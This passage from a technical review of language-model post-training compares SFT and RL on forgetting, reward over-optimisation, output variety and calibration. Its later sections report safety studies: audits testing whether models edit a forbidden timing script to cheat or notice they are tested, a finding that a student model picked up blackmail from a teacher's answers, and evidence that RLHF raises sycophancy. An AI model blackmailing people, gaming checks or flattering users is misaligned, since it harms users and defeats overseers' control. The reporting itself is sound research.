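Ordinary SFT raised the average score on the six other tests for both models, so its harm was concentrated in one ability. This complicates the best-known claim in this area, from Chu and colleagues (2025), which Lambert summarises as RL generalising where SFT memorises. Their claim concerns how well a trained model handles unfamiliar versions of its new task, but many people also cite it on the separate question of how well the model keeps its old abilities.

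Ren and colleagues replied in 2026 that the result depends on the data, the optimisation and the model. The evidence on forgetting supports them on all three. SFT on Countdown answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on other tasks by 36 points, while SFT on long mathematics solutions raised the same model's average on six other tests by 5 points. The two studies used different tests and settings, however. Clipping the updates preserved most of the IFEval score without changing the data. The same mathematics data lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by 3 points but raised Llama's by 12.

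### Forgetting across several stages

Developers usually train a model on many abilities, one after another. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four stages and then tried three ways of restoring the abilities it had lost. The search column shows accuracy on factual questions, and the retail column shows success on customer-service tasks with up to fifteen tools.

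| Training | AIME 2026 | Search | Retail | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| 1. Mathematics (RL) | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| 2. Search (SFT, then RL) | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| 3. E-commerce (SFT, then RL) | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| 4. Instructions (RL) | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Stage 4, then SFT on specialists' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
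| Stage 4, then on-policy distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Average of the four stages' weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

The e-commerce stage erased nearly all the gains in mathematics and search. Wang and colleagues link such overwriting to SFT, whose weight updates were typically three to seven times as large as those of RL. This link is plausible but not established, because the search stage also began with SFT and lowered the mathematics score by only 2.5 points, and the scores do not separate the effects of SFT from those of RL within a stage.

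The search score recovered from 14.6 to 33.5 in the last stage, which included no search training. The base model reached only 26.4 after RL on instructions alone, so the final model had probably kept some of what it learned in stage 2. Wang and colleagues had the later checkpoints predict the tokens of text written by the mathematics model. Where that model had been confident, the later checkpoints nearly always ranked the same token first. Most of the changes came at the few positions where it had been uncertain.

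Attempts at repair show that training on old text does not always preserve or restore a model's abilities. For the SFT repair, Wang and colleagues trained a specialist for each task, collected its correct answers, and trained a model on all four sets together. Mathematics and search recovered, but the IFEval score fell from 84.8 to 53.6, even though the data included answers from a specialist that scored 86.2. Giving each task an equal share of the data did not change that score. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on text that uses an ability protects that ability. Meta had more success with Llama 2, where adding older models' answers restored the lost ability to rhyme.

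On-policy distillation, with the checkpoint from the relevant stage as the teacher, worked better. Wang and colleagues added a forward-KL term to the usual loss at tokens where the teacher was uncertain, because training on search had collapsed with reverse KL alone. Averaging the weights was the best remedy in the 2023 comparison, but here it lowered the retail score by more than half. Averaging may work better for a model that needs to keep old abilities than for one that learned something new at each stage. All of these results come from one model and one order of stages.

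### Where the explanation fails

KL explains less of the forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments than in Shenfeld and colleagues'. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. KL still separated RL from SFT well, since GRPO had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting on every task. But it poorly predicted which of the two kinds of SFT would forget more. In four of the six comparisons between SFT on a model's own old answers and SFT on the 70B model's answers, the version with the smaller KL forgot more.

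Fresh samples are not enough to prevent forgetting either. InstructGPT's PPO stage used them with a KL penalty, but the model still got worse at reading and translation. The type of reward may explain this. With a pass-or-fail check, the closest policy that always passes has a KL divergence of only $\log(1/p)$ from the starting policy, where $p is the starting pass rate. That is 1.2 nats at a pass rate of 30%, and once every answer passes, the reward stops pushing the policy further. A reward model almost always scores one answer above another, so it can keep pushing the policy. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{50}$ at the optimum. The studies that found little forgetting under RL used automatic checks, so their conclusion may not carry over to RLHF.

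An uninformative reward can do harm too. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that RL with random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the policy's output more random and degraded its abilities. Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so the expected policy gradient is zero. The damage presumably comes from accumulated noise or from side effects of the algorithm.

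Training with an informative check can still make a model worse at something else. When Wang and colleagues trained the base model only to follow instructions, using RL without SFT, its score on AIME 2026 fell from 6.5% to zero. Perhaps the model learned to answer without working through the problem, though they did not test this. The KL on the training prompts and the source of the answers would not have revealed the loss, because neither measures how the model handles mathematics problems.

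## Over-optimisation, variety and safety behaviour

Forgetting affects abilities that the reward does not measure. But RL can also produce answers that people like less, because a reward model only estimates their preferences. This is called over-optimisation, and preventing it is one of the remaining reasons to keep likelihood training in the mixture. The others concern the variety of a model's answers, the accuracy of its probabilities, and its safety behaviour.

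### How quality falls while the reward rises

The three answers from the first section have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and reward-model scores of 0, 1 and 2. If people would score C at 0, the reward model is wrong about C and only B is any good.

| | Reference | Optimum, $\beta=1$ | Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.50 | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| True score | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.0001 |

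Mild optimisation moves probability from A to both B and C, which helps. Stronger optimisation moves probability from B to C, and the true score collapses while the reward model's score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern on GPT-3 models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a 6B "gold" reward model from InstructGPT took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

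$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. According to these formulas, best-of-$n$ has lost its entire gain when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak, and RL has lost its gain when the KL reaches $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

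Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement on average, so the expected true score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length after it has stopped helping.

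At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. In theory, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons works better. If the constants stay the same and the distances from each round add together, splitting a run into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. This supports Meta's use of weekly batches of new comparisons for Llama 2.

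DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in RL also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ selection reached, with $n$ up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same samples to approximate the optimum of KL-penalised RL. In both cases the peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the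 gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain, proportional to $\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$ apart from constants, where $K$ is the KL allowed and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log M$, so doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but for the smallest proxy they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The experiments confirm that limited preference data restricts how much optimisation is useful. Because they involved no policy training and no human preferences, they don't confirm that PPO or GRPO on a current chat model would follow the same curve.

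### Whether a likelihood term does more than stop early

A likelihood term would lower the reward model's score because it competes with the reward. Early stopping also lowers the score, so the likelihood term is more useful only if it gives better answers at the same score.

In the three-answer example it can. Drop the KL penalty and add a likelihood term on B with weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. A gets no probability, and the policy maximises

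$$\pi(B) + 2\,\big(1-\pi(B)\big) + \gamma\log\pi(B)$$

which gives $\pi(B) = \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the reward model's score is 1.5 and the true score is 0.5. A KL penalty that brings the reward model's score to the same 1.5 leaves the true score at 0.3, and no KL penalty can raise it above 0.38. The advantage comes from the extra information that B is a good answer. If the demonstration were A instead, the term would lower the reward model's score and leave the true score at zero. A term on unrelated web pages might not affect the choice between these answers at all.

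Experiments only partly support the idea that adding maximum-likelihood training limits over-optimisation. Paulus and colleagues' mixed loss gave more readable summaries than RL alone, but they did not compare it with an RL run stopped at the same automatic score, whose summaries might also have been readable. In InstructGPT, putting more weight on pretraining text lowered the reward but had little effect on human ratings, and the pretraining term could not replace the KL penalty.

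Liu and colleagues, whose theorem supports adding a likelihood term to DPO, treat a fall in the preferred answers' probability as a symptom of over-optimisation. The term clearly reduced that fall but improved the answers only slightly, if at all. A direct test for over-optimisation would be to plot true quality against the reward model's score, with and without the term, as Gao and colleagues did for the KL penalty. None of these three studies ran this test.

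### Variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers after every post-training stage of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, and found the largest loss at SFT. This differs from the standard account, in which RL narrows a model's range of answers and likelihood training preserves it. Kirk and colleagues had found in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. For the Olmo study, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

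| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The forward KL makes a model cover its training data, but that data can be much narrower than what the model could write before. The Think model's SFT answers came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It lost the most variety, nearly 80%, on questions about contested values and popular misconceptions. RL from the base model kept almost all the variety, even without a KL penalty. But the RL rewards were automatic checks, which give all correct answers the same score, so these results are weak evidence about RL with a reward model that scores some good answers higher than others.

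Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured correct answers alone, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, but only 38% on MBPP, a programming test. Keeping variety also does not guarantee good answers. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the variety, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

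More likelihood training can restore some variety if the examples are broader. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT and used about 2.2 million examples from more sources. It recovered a median of 40% of the variety lost in the earlier stage. Making the Think model answer without reasoning restored none, so the narrowing was in the weights and not in the format. Karouzos and colleagues did not test a likelihood term inside the RL loss. Such a term would presumably widen the range of answers only if its texts were varied and resembled the prompts being answered.

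### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. Likelihood training encourages this directly. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70% of the time, and the model gives "yes" a probability of $c$. The average loss,

$$-0.7\log c - 0.3\log(1-c)$$

is lowest at $c = 0.7$. RL that pays one point for a correct answer has an expected reward of $0.7c + 0.3(1-c)$, which is highest when the model always says "yes". A KL penalty limits the distortion but does not prevent it. With a calibrated reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy says "yes" 99% of the time.

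*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a comparison that closely fits this prediction. It tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. However, the base models in the study became underconfident on mathematics problems when allowed to reason before answering.

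Results for Llama 2 are consistent with this but harder to interpret. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the base model was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while Llama 2-Chat's answers depended more on the wording. The comparison covers Meta's whole pipeline, which included far more likelihood training than PPO, so it does not show that PPO made the model worse.

The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested chat models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a finding that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also attributes the problem to scoring rules, because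 most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Adding a likelihood term would not remove that incentive, but penalising wrong answers more than abstentions would.

SFT after RL can repair calibration, at least on the tasks it covers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose training had ended with RL, and compared further SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO, and DPO gave similar results to GRPO. The training data covered the same seven benchmark tasks used for testing and included exercises where the model judged its own answers, so the result may not extend to ordinary conversation.

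However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT on general instruction data can significantly worsen calibration on questions in other languages. Smoothing, which usually means training towards slightly less than full probability on the correct token, reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. These findings are compatible with SFT improving calibration in other cases, because the likelihood loss rewards accurate probabilities only on the training distribution.

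PPO-ptx would probably do little for calibration in chat. In OpenAI's test of social bias, its pretraining term kept GPT-3's probabilities almost unchanged on sentences shown alone, but not on sentences that followed an instruction. Similarly, the term may keep a model calibrated on web pages while the model remains overconfident in its answers to users.

### Which stage sets Gemini's safety behaviour

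In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported that RLHF did not seem to be the stage that makes Gemini safe, despite its reputation for doing so in chat models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research post, the team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, without any RL, and compared them with the production models, which had been through every training stage.

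The team measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless prompts that merely looked harmful. The team also posed single-prompt dilemmas and had another model judge whether the answer was misaligned and whether the tested model seemed to know it was being tested. To measure cheating, the team put the model in a container, asked it to speed up an algorithm, and gave it a timing script it was not allowed to edit. Finally, the team ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised user prompts from AI Studio and had a model look for undesirable behaviour in the reasoning and answers.

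The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores throughout. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. The team had expected otherwise, and cautioned that the result might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

One reader suggested that Google's post-training team might be bad at safety RL, in which case the finding would be about Google's RL, not RL in general. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it compares Gemini with and without the stages Google ran. The same reader thought the audits might miss the properties that RL changes. Models with similar scores on these tests could still differ elsewhere, particularly in long conversations. The comparison on user prompts is also weaker than its size suggests. The team says many of the flagged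 cases were probably false alarms, and false alarms that are equally common in both models make the models look more alike.

Another reader asked what "SFT" meant. The term could mean only training on ordinary datasets of answers, or it could mean every post-training step with a likelihood loss, including training a model on answers it gave under a special system prompt. Under the broader meaning, the finding would also cover methods like Meta's context distillation for Llama 2. Others asked whether the experiment had used exactly the production data and settings, and how much of the effect came from pretraining alone. The post does not include scores for the pretrained models before SFT, so readers cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT.

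SFT answers often come from models that have already been through RL. A model can therefore acquire a behaviour through SFT alone even though the behaviour originated in an earlier model's RL.

### Installing, strengthening and preserving a behaviour

Three claims are easy to confuse: that demonstrations teach a model a behaviour, that RL strengthens it, and that a likelihood term preserves it during RL. The evidence for each is quite different.

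The first has the best support, much of it from a Google DeepMind follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, changing only which model wrote the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With Olmo's original answers, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, it did neither. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also moved the student's scores towards the teacher's. Negative emotion, which appeared when a user kept telling the model it was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

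Removing the offending examples hardly helped. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the answers to the 5% of prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did little. A likelihood loss has no negative examples, so deleting a bad answer does not discourage the behaviour, and the model generalises from the remaining answers. A replacement answer trains it to do something else. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. It increased when the team used Gemini's answers for just 89 safety prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused, which made up less than 1% of the data.

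Demonstrations can also teach good behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports training Gemini 3 Flash first on documents describing desirable traits and then on chats demonstrating them. The chats instilled the traits robustly, and the model showed them even in situations unlike the training data.

Documents that only describe good behaviour seem to have a weaker effect. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) tests this on three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. Before post-training, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing an aligned action, another on documents about AIs choosing a misaligned one, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the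 documents, but their average scores on realistic tests of agents were indistinguishable. OpenAI concludes that RL outweighed the earlier training outside the training distribution. RL does not always make behaviour worse, however. Most of the chat scores for alignment improved during RL, even though the rewards concerned only reasoning tasks.

An experiment with a harmless behaviour clearly supports the claim that RL strengthens existing behaviour. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for writing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B initially wrote it 3.5% of the time, and RL raised this to 99.9%. Qwen3-8B never wrote it, and RL did not change this. SFT on data in which a fifth of the examples were the quotation taught Qwen3-8B to write it 43% of the time, and RL then raised this to 100%.

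This division of labour depends on the reward being all-or-nothing. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Reward models give graded scores, so RLHF might gradually build up an undesired habit even if no demonstration contained it. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts, is a plausible example, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that RLHF can increase it.

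The third claim, that a likelihood term preserves safe behaviour during RL, has hardly any direct evidence. In the Gemini experiment, the behaviour from SFT apparently survived RL, but Google does not publish its RL loss, so it is unclear whether the loss included a likelihood term on the SFT answers, which may have preserved the behaviour. OpenAI's comparison of PPO and PPO-ptx isolated a likelihood term, but the term was on web text, and it brought back some of GPT-3's false answers along with its skills. To test the claim, a developer would have to run the same RL twice from one SFT model, adding a likelihood term on safe demonstrations in only one run, and compare how often each resulting model gives unsafe answers.
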